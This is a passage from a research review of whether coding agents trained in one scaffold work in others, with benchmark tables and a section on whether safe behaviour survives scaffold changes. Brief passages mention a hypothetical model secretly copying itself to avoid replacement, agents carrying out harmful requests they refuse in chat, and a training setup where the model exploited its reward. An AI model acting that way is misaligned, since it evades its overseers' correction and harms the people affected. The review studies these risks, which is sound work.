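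They argue that all four scaffolds run the same basic loop of action and result, so a model that can work in one should be able to work in the others. They also argue that planning is the most likely source of trouble, because the scaffolds differ most visibly there. But they acknowledge that scaffolds also differ in tool definitions, parsers, turn management and the handling of long histories, and one large loss in their table came from unreadable tool calls in OpenCode, not from planning.

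The retained gains don't fit the explanation well either. Claude Code and OpenCode both have a planning phase, but Nebius kept 78% of its gain in one and 33% in the other. SWE-Lego kept its whole gain in mini-swe-agent, which has no planning structure.

In a first test, the researchers asked two of the fine-tuned models to write a plan before starting work. Nebius gained 2.4 points in Claude Code and 2.2 in OpenCode, and Nex-N1 gained 2.0 and 1.8. These gains are small given that Nebius had improved 16 points less in OpenCode than in OpenHands. The researchers also didn't run the test in OpenHands, the training scaffold, where planning might have helped just as much.

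#### Plans from stronger models

In the next experiment, the researchers ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct in Claude Code and changed only the source of the plan. Without a plan, the model solved 42.8% of the tasks. It solved 48.2% with its own plan, 49.2% with one from the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. With plans from Claude Opus 4.5, it solved 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on whether Claude Code could pass some of the planning to other models.

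A better plan helps, but a plan from a stronger model can contain much of the solution. The planning model had up to 500 turns to explore the repository, so it could find the faulty file, work out the cause and describe the repair, leaving the smaller model to make the change. The 15-point gain may therefore mostly reflect the stronger model's diagnosis.

Thangarajah and colleagues note that this gain exceeds the 8.4-point gap between SWE-Lego's scores in OpenHands and Claude Code. The comparison doesn't show that missing planning habits caused SWE-Lego's lower score in Claude Code, because a plan from Claude Sonnet might help just as much in OpenHands, where SWE-Lego's training should have given it the right habits.

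#### Training on plans

To see whether a model could learn to plan, the researchers again used SFT to train the same Qwen3-Coder model, on trajectories from 576 solved tasks. GLM-4.7, a larger open-weight model, had produced these trajectories in Claude Code by writing a plan and then carrying it out. One copy of Qwen3-Coder learned only from the planning phase, and another learned from both planning and execution.

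In Claude Code, without a separate planning step, the plan-only copy solved 53.8% of the tasks, 11 points more than before training, and the second copy solved 52.8%. When asked to plan first, the plan-only copy solved 53.2% and the second copy 55.8%. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that both copies had learned implicit planning, but that only the second had learned to use an explicit plan.

The evidence for the first conclusion also fits a simpler one, that the plan-only copy improved because it learned to use Claude Code's tools or to diagnose bugs more like a stronger model. The planning data contain 14,162 turns, about 25 per task, which is far more than it takes to write down a plan. Most of them presumably show GLM-4.7 searching and reading the repository with those tools. The definition of implicit planning is broad enough to include much of this tool use and diagnosis.

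The second conclusion depends on small differences. An explicit plan changed the two copies' scores by −0.6 and +3.0 points. Even with outcomes paired by task, the 3.6-point gap between these changes is within two standard errors if outcomes change between runs as often as they did when Liu and Han reran their agents. For future work, the paper lists controls that could settle the question, such as training on execution alone, on equal amounts of text or on deliberately poor plans.

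#### Does the planning skill carry over?

Finally, the researchers tested the copy trained on both phases in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. The table gives the results in percent, and each pair of columns compares the original and trained models under the same planning condition.

| Scaffold | Original, no plan | Trained, no plan | Original, own plan | Trained, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (used in training) | 42.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 | 55.8 |
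| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 |

Without a plan, the model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 1.6 in OpenCode (16% of the Claude Code gain) and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent (38%). With its own plan, it gained 7.6 points in Claude Code, 2.0 in OpenCode (26%) and 5.2 in mini-swe-agent (68%).

The paper's headline gains for the unfamiliar scaffolds are larger: 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent. But the paper compares the trained model using a plan against the original model without one, so these figures include what the original model would have gained just from being asked to plan.

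All the changes are positive, and a model that had learned only Claude Code's conventions would probably not have improved in other scaffolds. But the gains in OpenCode are too small to distinguish from chance. If training changes as many outcomes as a change of model did in Liu and Han's tests, the standard error is about 2.3 points, and the 5.2-point gain in mini-swe-agent is just over twice that.

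Thangarajah and colleagues expect the skill to help more in scaffolds whose conventions resemble Claude Code's. As expected, the model gained most in Claude Code. But it gained more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, although only OpenCode shares Claude Code's planning phase. They also report that the benefit of an explicit plan grew after training, but it grew only slightly in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent, and in Claude Code it shrank from 5.4 to 3.0 points.

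These experiments show that better plans raise scores and that a small set of trajectories can teach a model useful habits, but not that planning conventions caused the losses in the first table. A more direct test would compare a fine-tuned model with its base in one scaffold, with and without the planning phase, keeping the tools and parser the same. If planning conventions caused the losses, adding or removing the phase should affect the fine-tuned model more than the base.

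### Do leading models do better in their developers' own scaffolds?

A developer that trains a model by RL mainly in its own scaffold might give it habits that work best there. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark where models build AI agents for scientific applications, Claude Code and Codex mostly outperformed a shared scaffold when each ran its own developer's models. The paper names tuning to the developer's tools and prompting style as a possible reason. It also notes that the developers' scaffolds used two to three times as many tokens, which could produce an advantage without any such tuning.

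Two studies of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 seem to give opposite answers. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the larger gap between scaffolds. It tested eight models, each in four scaffolds, on 67 office tasks in ten languages, such as reconciling accounts, reviewing contracts and translating software. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit. The paper calls the score "Pass@1", but it is the average score in the best of up to three runs, not the share of tasks solved in one attempt. The table shows six of the eight models.

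| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.797 | 0.709 | 0.800 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.793 | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.682 |

Opus 4.8 scored 0.225 higher in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 had nearly the same score in every scaffold. For the five models made by neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, Claude Code's average lead over Codex was only 0.02, so the two Claude models' larger gap reflects a worse fit with Codex than the other models had, not a general advantage of Claude Code at these tasks.

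A model can do poorly in Codex without being specially suited to Claude Code. Opus 4.7 did as well in Hermes, a minimal scaffold with only a shell, as in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored highest in Hermes, and slightly lower in Codex than in Claude Code. Of the three models from the two companies, only Opus 4.8 did clearly better in its developer's scaffold than in every alternative.

The Claude models did worse in Codex partly because they were inconsistent there. Counting only the best of three attempts at each task shrank the gap between Claude Code and Codex from 0.185 to 0.062 for Opus 4.7, and from 0.225 to 0.141 for Opus 4.8. Connecting Codex to another company's model could also have caused problems, as it did when Thangarajah and colleagues tried to run a substitute model in Codex CLI.

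The scores have no confidence intervals, and some look odd. GPT-5.5 scores 0.815 in Claude Code both on its best single run and when the best of three attempts is taken for each task, which requires one run to have been at least as good as the other two on essentially every task. In OpenClaw, the same model's score rises from 0.794 to 0.917 between those two measures. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so small gaps between scaffolds deserve little weight.

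#### A test on private code

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared the developers' scaffolds with deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with models from several companies. Of the 80 tasks, 61 came from private code repositories and 19 were programming-contest problems published after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. Each model attempted each task twice in each scaffold.

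| Model and tasks | Developer's scaffold | deepagents | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all tasks | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, repository tasks | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, contest problems | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5, all tasks | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
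| GPT-5.5, repository tasks | 41.8% | 40.2% | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
| GPT-5.5, contest problems | 100% | 100% | 0 |

On average, neither model did detectably better in its developer's scaffold. But the intervals are wide, and the results are compatible with an advantage of 7 points for Opus or 6 for GPT-5.5.

The average for Opus also combines much worse results in Anthropic's scaffold on repository tasks with much better ones on contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and treats it as a pattern that needs a new test. If the pattern holds up, the average depends largely on the mix of tasks. With equal numbers of each kind, Opus would have scored about 7 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold.

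The 20-minute limit may have favoured the developers' scaffolds. Opus ran out of time in 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents but in only one attempt in Anthropic's scaffold. The grader still scored whatever repair existed at that point, and 11 of the 32 passed. With more time, some of the other 21 might have passed.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The largest gap in *PolyWorkBench* appears when Claude runs in a competitor's scaffold, which Arjmandi didn't test. The studies also used different tasks, and Arjmandi's results suggest that the kind of task can reverse the direction of the effect, even for the same model.

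#### Newer models and other tasks

In a larger comparison, *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, and both models in OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. The three benchmarks cover general terminal use (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and difficult command-line tasks (63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4). Scores are out of 100.

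| Model and benchmark | Developer's scaffold | Average of the other four | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |

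Li, Zhou and colleagues compare each developer's scaffold with the best alternative and find no reliable advantage. This is a demanding test, because the best of four noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the average alternative on every benchmark, while Codex was within 2 points of it. Comparing with the average is a better way to tell whether a model suits its developer's scaffold unusually well, though a user who can try several scaffolds may care most about the best one.

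Claude's lead could still come from Claude Code being a better scaffold for these tasks, rather than from a special match between the model and the scaffold, because the study ran no other company's model in Claude Code. *PolyWorkBench* avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold.

The trajectories show how a model's habits can suit or clash with a scaffold. PI's shell has no default time limit, and 34 runs in PI got stuck on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on most shell calls there, and PI was its best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks. Kimi K3 repeatedly called the OpenHands editing tool without a required argument. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, which ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Training could have produced either habit, but the study has no earlier versions of the models to compare.

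Smaller comparisons are similarly mixed:

- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested models on AI research and development. Compared with Claude Code, Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score was 0.055 higher in Kimi's own scaffold, but it was also 0.046 higher in the neutral OpenCode. For GPT-5.5, Codex added 0.019 and OpenCode 0.014. Nearly all of the apparent home advantage therefore appeared in a neutral scaffold too.
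- In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), where models try to improve a scaffold, the developer's own scaffold was better for 9 combinations of model and task and a shared one for 11. When the scaffold being improved was for GAIA questions, both GPT models did much better in Codex, while the Claude models showed little difference.
- On the 21 biology tasks of *scBench-Long* (2026), Opus 4.8 solved 8 tasks at least once in three attempts in both Claude Code and PI. GPT-5.4 solved 1 in Codex and 6 in PI. Samples this small can't establish a general pattern.
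- Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's own command-line scaffold on their 45 hard coding tasks. It solved 21, compared with 19 to 23 in the three scaffolds from other developers.

### Why a home advantage doesn't show overfitting

All these comparisons test only finished models, so a gap between Claude Code and another scaffold may have existed before the latest round of RL, and may even have shrunk during it.

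A developer can match a model to a scaffold by training the model to use it, or by rewriting the scaffold's instructions and tools to suit a finished model. The second approach changes no weights, so any resulting advantage does not come from overfitting. Li, Zhou and colleagues point out that companies design their scaffolds primarily for their own products.

A model can also do worse in another scaffold because it lacks instructions rather than training. In *ClawsBench* (2026), which simulates office software, four models without extra guidance completed 2 to 29 percentage points more tasks in their developers' scaffolds than in OpenClaw. After the researchers added written guidance on the tasks and a general prompt to both scaffolds, GPT-5.4's gap fell from 29 points to 6 and Opus 4.6's from 17 to 1. The weights had not changed, so the models could evidently work well in OpenClaw once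 they had the right information.

The lack of a home advantage is equally hard to interpret. Suppose a model scored 5 points lower in Codex than in PI before training, and training in Codex then raised its score by 10 points there but by only 5 in PI. The final scores would be equal, even though half the gain did not carry over to PI. Arjmandi's finding of no clear average difference therefore doesn't rule out that some of what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 gained from training depends on a particular scaffold.

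In an RL experiment from *Polar*, cited by Li, Zhou and colleagues, training the same Qwen model in different scaffolds raised its score by only 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold, but by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have learned Qwen Code's conventions before this training, leaving little to gain there. It may also have started with formatting problems in Codex that RL could easily correct. The experiment measured each gain in the scaffold used for training, so it can't show whether the gains would carry over to a different scaffold. Anthropic or OpenAI could test this for a commercial model by running versions from before and after agent training in both the developer's own scaffold and a neutral one.

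## Can training make agents robust to scaffold changes?

Training on varied tool formats probably makes a model less dependent on any one format, but there is little evidence yet that training in several scaffolds teaches skills that carry over to a new one. Developers who vary their training data report fairly steady scores across scaffolds, but they test mostly in scaffolds they also trained in. The clearest ablations (experiments that add, remove or vary one part of the training) concern tool formats and irrelevant text, not whole scaffolds.

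### Varying the tool format

The simplest method varies the format of the model's tool calls but keeps the tasks the same. In a JSON format, the call that corrects line 42 of `client.py` might be `{"name": "edit", "arguments": {"line": 42, "text": "while tries <= limit:"}}`. In a Python-style format, it might be `edit(line=42, text="while tries <= limit:")`. If the format changes from one training example to the next, memorising one doesn't help, and the model has to use the format defined in the prompt. Similarly, shuffling the tool list would keep the agent in the earlier example from relying on a tool's position.

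The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using this method on an open-weight coding model. The developers varied how the prompt lists the tools, how the model writes a call and how the result comes back. The formats included JSON, Python-style calls, TypeScript-style interfaces and several kinds of XML. One XML format was new and lets the model write long passages of code without the escape characters that JSON requires.

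To test the method, the Qwen team varied the number of formats while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats, which is good evidence that variety helped. It is weaker evidence of robustness to new formats, because each added format makes it more likely that the training data include the test format or a similar one, and the team doesn't say whether it held the test format out. The experiment also seems to concern supervised training on recorded trajectories, not RL.

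During RL, the team added a penalty for malformed tool calls. A program checks every call, and training discourages the tokens of an invalid call even if the trajectory later succeeds. Otherwise, when an agent corrected a malformed call and completed the task, training would reinforce the malformed call along with everything else. In a single scaffold, the penalty could tie the agent more closely to one format, so its value for robustness depends on training with varied formats.

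The team then measured how often models wrote correctly formatted calls in five coding scaffolds. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model | Worst scaffold | Best scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 49.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 100.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 93.7 |

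Qwen3-Coder-Next was among the most consistent models, but its developers created the benchmark themselves and used in-house benchmarks to guide the model's training. The scores also measure only whether a tool call was formatted correctly, not whether it was the right call to make.

Results on complete tasks are less consistent. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 70.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, 71.1% in mini-swe-agent and 71.3% in OpenHands. On a version of the benchmark with more programming languages, its scores in the same scaffolds were 62.8%, 56.2% and 64.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 36.2% of the tasks in a JSON version of the Terminus scaffold but only 25.8% in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold.

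None of these was a test in an unfamiliar scaffold. The training data included trajectories from SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. The team had reason to include so many, because it had found that trajectories from one scaffold gave only limited help in others. That finding, which Thangarajah and colleagues cite, comes from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict a large body of specialised text, so it is not evidence about RL either.

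### Varying the whole scaffold

A developer can also run RL in several complete scaffolds, which varies the system prompt, the tools and the handling of history as well as the call format. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek ran RL in its own DeepSeek Harness, in several versions of Claude Code, and in a mixture of scaffolds that included OpenCode and Pi. Between runs, it merged the weights of models trained in different scaffolds and started further training from the merged model.

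DeepSeek tested the finished model in eight configurations, with the same tasks and settings in each. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two benchmarks of coding and command-line work, and whether DeepSeek names the scaffold in its description of RL training.

| Scaffold | Named in the account of RL | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
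| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

The scores span 8.7 points on one benchmark and 6.5 on the other. DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds and considers this consistent with the model's varied training data. But DeepSeek's description of RL includes six of the eight configurations, so most of the table shows how well the model works in scaffolds it was trained with.

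Codex and mini-SWE may have been new to the model. It did very well in mini-SWE, but that scaffold's only tool is a shell, as in the Minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness, so it was fairly familiar even if DeepSeek never trained the model in it. In Codex, which is less like Minimal mode, the model had its lowest score on one benchmark and nearly its lowest on the other. These low scores aren't clear evidence of overfitting, because the model did about equally badly in OpenCode, where it had trained.

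DeepSeek does not report training a copy of the model on the same amount of data from a single scaffold for comparison. It also changed much else, including the model's architecture and the training tasks, and finished by training the model to imitate more than 40 other models. The steady scores could come from training on varied scaffolds, from a generally stronger model, or from both.

The multi-scaffold experiment by Le and colleagues kept one scaffold out of training, but it also lacks a comparison model trained in a single scaffold. Its gains were tiny even in the training scaffolds, where the 99% interval for the larger gain ran from −0.21 to +1.75 points. The lack of a significant gain in the fifth, held-out scaffold is therefore almost no evidence about whether larger gains would carry over. Nex-N1 learned from trajectories in many formats and still did much worse in some scaffolds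 than in others, which leaves the same question open for supervised training.

### Training inside an unmodified scaffold

RL training needs a record of exactly which tokens the model wrote and how probable each one was when it was written, but many scaffolds keep only the text. Re-creating the tokens from the text is unreliable, because software may split a word such as "limit" into one token or into "lim" and "it". If the split differs from the original, training adjusts the probability of tokens that the model never produced.

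*Polar* solves this with the same proxy that connects a scaffold to a substitute model. For each request, the proxy records the prompt's tokens, the reply's tokens and their probabilities. When the run ends, Polar joins the recorded calls into longer training examples wherever one prompt begins with the whole previous prompt. It marks only the model's own tokens for training, not the tool results or the text the scaffold added. If the scaffold has summarised the history or handed work to a second agent, Polar starts a separate example. A grader then tests the repair and assigns the reward.

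Joining the calls saves a lot of computation. Over the same three training steps, it reduced the number of examples from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 minutes to 35.2. When the researchers instead treated every call as a separate example that received the whole run's reward, the model learned to exploit the reward.

The researchers used Polar to train four copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 293 coding tasks with GRPO, the group-based RL method described earlier. They trained each copy in one scaffold and tested it on SWE-bench Verified only in that scaffold.

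| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified before RL | After RL | Training success, first ten steps | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 9.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 28.8% | 67.0% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 61.6% | 66.0% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 61.6% | 76.2% |

The researchers attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and conventions. Even after RL, the model solved fewer tasks in Codex than it had solved before RL in any of the other three scaffolds. RL can therefore recover much of the performance a model loses in a poorly matched scaffold, but not all of it.

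In Claude Code, success on the training tasks rose by 38 points between the first and last ten steps, but the benchmark score rose by only 5. Those steps used different tasks, so part of the 38 points may reflect easier tasks at the end. Still, the gap suggests that the agent may have learned something about the training repositories that helped little on new ones, even when the scaffold stayed the same.

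The researchers already had the starting model's score in all four scaffolds, so testing each trained copy in the other three would have taken only 12 more evaluations. Those results would have shown, for example, how much of the 22.6-point gain in Codex came from better code repair and how much came from familiarity with Codex.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) describes another system for RL inside existing scaffolds and reports that gains carried over to scaffolds not used in training, and that some scaffolds were much harder to learn than others. RL mainly made the agents more reliable. They checked their own actions, used more of the tools a task required and finished multi-step plans. Habits like these don't depend on a tool's name, so it makes sense that they would carry over.

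This is the most direct positive finding about RL and unseen scaffolds, but the paper's conclusion doesn't include a figure for how much of the improvement transfers. It could be 20% or 90%, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model in another scaffold. Transfer from one scaffold also doesn't show that training in several would increase transfer.

### Adding irrelevant text to what the agent sees

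Researchers can also vary the observations instead of the tools. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant details to a text environment during RL. In a household task about slicing an apple, the observation might include a blue wall or a monitor showing a shopping page. The task, actions and reward stayed the same. This was meant to teach the agent to pick out the relevant information instead of relying on patterns specific to one environment.

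They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, with and without the additions, and tested each trained model in the other environments. A fourth environment, SciWorld, sets laboratory tasks. The agents needed some initial ability, so the researchers prepared two starting models. One had gone through a short period of RL in WebShop, and the other through SFT on trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table gives the average success rate in the environments not used for the main RL training. (The averages come from the paper's individual scores, because its summary percentages for the first starting model don't match its stated formula.)

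| Starting model | Main RL training | Before RL | After ordinary RL | After RL with irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief RL | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| Brief RL | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Brief RL | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| SFT | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| SFT | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| SFT | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Adding irrelevant text during RL helped in all six comparisons, with each result averaged over three training runs. The two versions of RL differed only in the added text, so the comparison isolates its effect. But the text typically undid only about a third of the damage from RL, and the average never returned to its level before RL.

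The result concerns new environments, not new scaffolds. A scaffold that fills the prompt with reminders and status messages resembles an observation with irrelevant details, so the method might help there too. It seems less likely to help with a new action syntax, which the agent has to use rather than ignore. Training two copies of a coding agent in one scaffold, with and without irrelevant text, and testing both in another would show whether the method helps with scaffold changes. The contrastive loss that Aissi and colleagues used goes further by training the model directly to represent two versions of a prompt alike, but they tested it only on small models in text environments.

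Liu, Guan and colleagues also found that preparing a model with SFT can make it lose more performance during later RL in environments the SFT data left out. Their SFT data included WebShop but not Sokoban. After RL in Sokoban, the SFT-prepared model's WebShop score fell by only 11%, compared with 56% for the other starting model. But after RL in WebShop, its Sokoban score fell by 36%, while the other model's barely changed. If scaffolds behave in the same way, SFT on a few popular ones would protect performance in those but make performance in a less common one more likely to fall.

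### The costs of variety

Each scaffold added to training needs its own attempts at the training tasks. DeepSeek reports that training its model required millions of sandboxes (isolated environments for running agents) at once, though the sandboxes also differed in ways other than their scaffolds.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more scaffolds also weakens the learning signal. Group-based RL learns nothing from a group in which every attempt has the same outcome. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a group is

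pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ,

where k is the number of attempts in the group. With a success rate of 10% and 16 attempts in one scaffold, the chance is about 19%. With four attempts in each of four scaffolds and a separate comparison within each, it rises to about 66% per group. Le and colleagues had this problem in practice: 55% of their trajectories provided no signal when they compared rewards within each scaffold.

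One solution is to compare all the attempts at a task, whichever scaffold they used. Suppose four attempts succeed in scaffold A and four fail in scaffold B. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success scores +1 and each failure −1. Every attempt now affects training, but the model can't choose its scaffold. In B, training discourages everything the model tried without reinforcing anything better, and some of those attempts may have failed only because B is harder to use.

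Le and colleagues compared the two approaches on identical trajectories. Pooling the rewards gave every trajectory a signal, but a simple classifier could then partly predict the scaffold from a trajectory's score. Over three training runs, pooling changed the score in the held-out scaffold by an average of +0.16 points (95% interval −0.41 to +0.72), so the extra signal brought no clear benefit. They also describe HarnessBandit, a system meant to use attempts more efficiently. It picks a scaffold for each batch by estimating how much the model can learn there and whether the resulting changes would also help in the other scaffolds.

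Variety might also lower a model's best score in any one scaffold, since it gets less practice there. The evidence for this is mixed. The Qwen team's model scored higher on a benchmark when trained with more tool formats and no extra data. In the experiments that added irrelevant text, the gain in the training environment changed by between −4 and +4 points, although the researchers warn that too much of it makes the tasks too hard to learn. When Xi and colleagues trained on a mixture of environments, the results in most of them were close to those from separate training. A fair test for scaffolds would train one model in a single scaffold and another in several, with the same total number of attempts, and compare them in the scaffold they share.

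A more basic worry is that the model may learn each scaffold separately. It could follow one set of habits when it recognises the opening of a Claude Code prompt and another when it recognises OpenHands. Such a model would score very well in every training scaffold but have no advantage in a new one. Scores from familiar scaffolds, including those in the table of DeepSeek's results, can't rule this out.

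Le and colleagues found that their agents behaved differently in different scaffolds. They measured how often an agent took actions such as searching, editing and running tests, then compared these frequencies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference between scaffolds was 0.17 to 0.35, while the difference between the models before and after RL in the same scaffold was at most 0.003. This doesn't prove that the agents had separate skills for each scaffold, because a good agent should also act differently when its tools are different.

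To test whether training in several scaffolds gives a model shared skills or separate habits for each, researchers could teach it something new in only one of them. For example, they could take a model that already works well in both Claude Code and OpenHands and train it to repair database errors in Claude Code alone. If it also gets better at repairing them in OpenHands, it uses a shared skill in both scaffolds. If it improves only in Claude Code, the earlier training taught it to use each scaffold separately.

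### The case for specialisation

A company that always ships a model with its own scaffold may have little reason to make the model robust to other scaffolds. Its customers never use the model in those scaffolds, so training there is practice for settings that don't matter to them. The company can also change its scaffold to suit the model, while a developer aiming for robustness can't.

*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) extends this approach by changing the scaffold during RL. As the model improves and its problems change, the system updates the scaffold's tools and hooks (code that runs automatically at certain points), while a second model writes advice based on earlier trajectories. With a 9-billion-parameter model, this method scored 9.8 points higher than ordinary GRPO on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. It also outperformed GRPO in OpenHands.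 The gains are for the model and scaffold together, so they don't show how the model would do without the scaffold that developed alongside it. This doesn't matter if the model will always be used with that scaffold. DeepSeek also plans to design models and scaffolds together, even though it presents robustness across scaffolds as a strength of its current model.

Whether specialisation pays depends on how often people will use the model elsewhere. Suppose a specialised model solves 60% of tasks in its own scaffold and 40% in others, while a more robust model solves 57% and 52%. The specialised model is 3 points better at home and 12 points worse elsewhere. It solves more tasks overall as long as the share of work done in other scaffolds is below

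3 / (3 + 12) = 20%.

That share may be close to zero for a closed product, but it could easily be most of the use for an open-weight model. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* notes that users often define their own tool formats in the system prompt. GLM-4.7's results, which range from 0% to 100% correctly formatted calls, show how badly a model can fail when someone picks the wrong scaffold.

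Even when one company controls both the model and the scaffold, the scaffold keeps changing. DeepSeek tested its model in four releases of Claude Code, from 2.1.105 to 2.1.259, and the scores stayed within 1.4 points of each other on both benchmarks. This suggests that small updates have little effect, but DeepSeek had trained the model in several Claude Code versions, so a model trained in only one might be less stable. Replacing the tools or the way the scaffold handles history would be a larger change than any of these updates. Users can also add their own tools, which the model then has to use based only on the tools' descriptions.

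A company that specialises can limit these risks by training on several versions of its own scaffold, retraining after a major redesign, or keeping an adapter that accepts the old tool calls. The adapter takes little work, but it only handles differences in format. It can't restore information that the model has learned to depend on if the new version removes it.

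## Does trained safe behaviour hold when the scaffold changes?

Models that behave safely in chat often behave less safely once a scaffold gives them tools, although some chat-only training improves how agents act. Researchers know much less about whether safe behaviour in one agent scaffold carries over to another.

Refusing harmful requests, answering honestly and staying within a task's authorised scope are trained behaviours, just as using an `edit` tool is. But a change of scaffold that lowers an agent's capability score can raise its safety score. An agent that can't write a valid tool call fails its task, but it also can't delete a database or send out a private file, so it looks safer. Rare failures also matter more for safety. An agent that fails to repair 1% of bugs is excellent, but one that leaks customer data in 1% of its runs may be unusable.

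### Can a model's answers predict what an agent will do?

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents built on the same model. In their example, a questionnaire tells a model that a version with more safety training will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in that position would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and an email that announces the new version and mentions its fine-tuning only in passing.

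They describe four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent:

- **Inputs.** A questionnaire gives a short description that highlights the moral issue. An agent receives a long stream of information and may have to work out the important facts for itself.
- **Outputs.** A model answering a questionnaire usually picks from a few listed options. An agent assembles its own course of action from many tool calls, each of which may look harmless.
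- **Interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply. An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them.
- **Internal processing.** A scaffold may prompt the model to plan, keep notes for it and retrieve information from earlier work.

These differences make it risky to assume that answers predict actions, but they don't rule it out. Answers only need to correlate with behaviour to predict it. For example, a personality questionnaire can predict who will talk to strangers at a party, even though the two situations are very different.

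Some of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite concerns ability rather than safe behaviour. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, but this is weak evidence of whether the model would misuse its tools. Other studies they cite are more relevant because they found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that the question is still open.

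They make a similar argument about safety training, which typically compares two text answers to a short prompt. Adding a scaffold to the training would help but may not be enough, because once a developer offers a model through an API (an interface for other companies' software), customers can put it in scaffolds the developer has never seen.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

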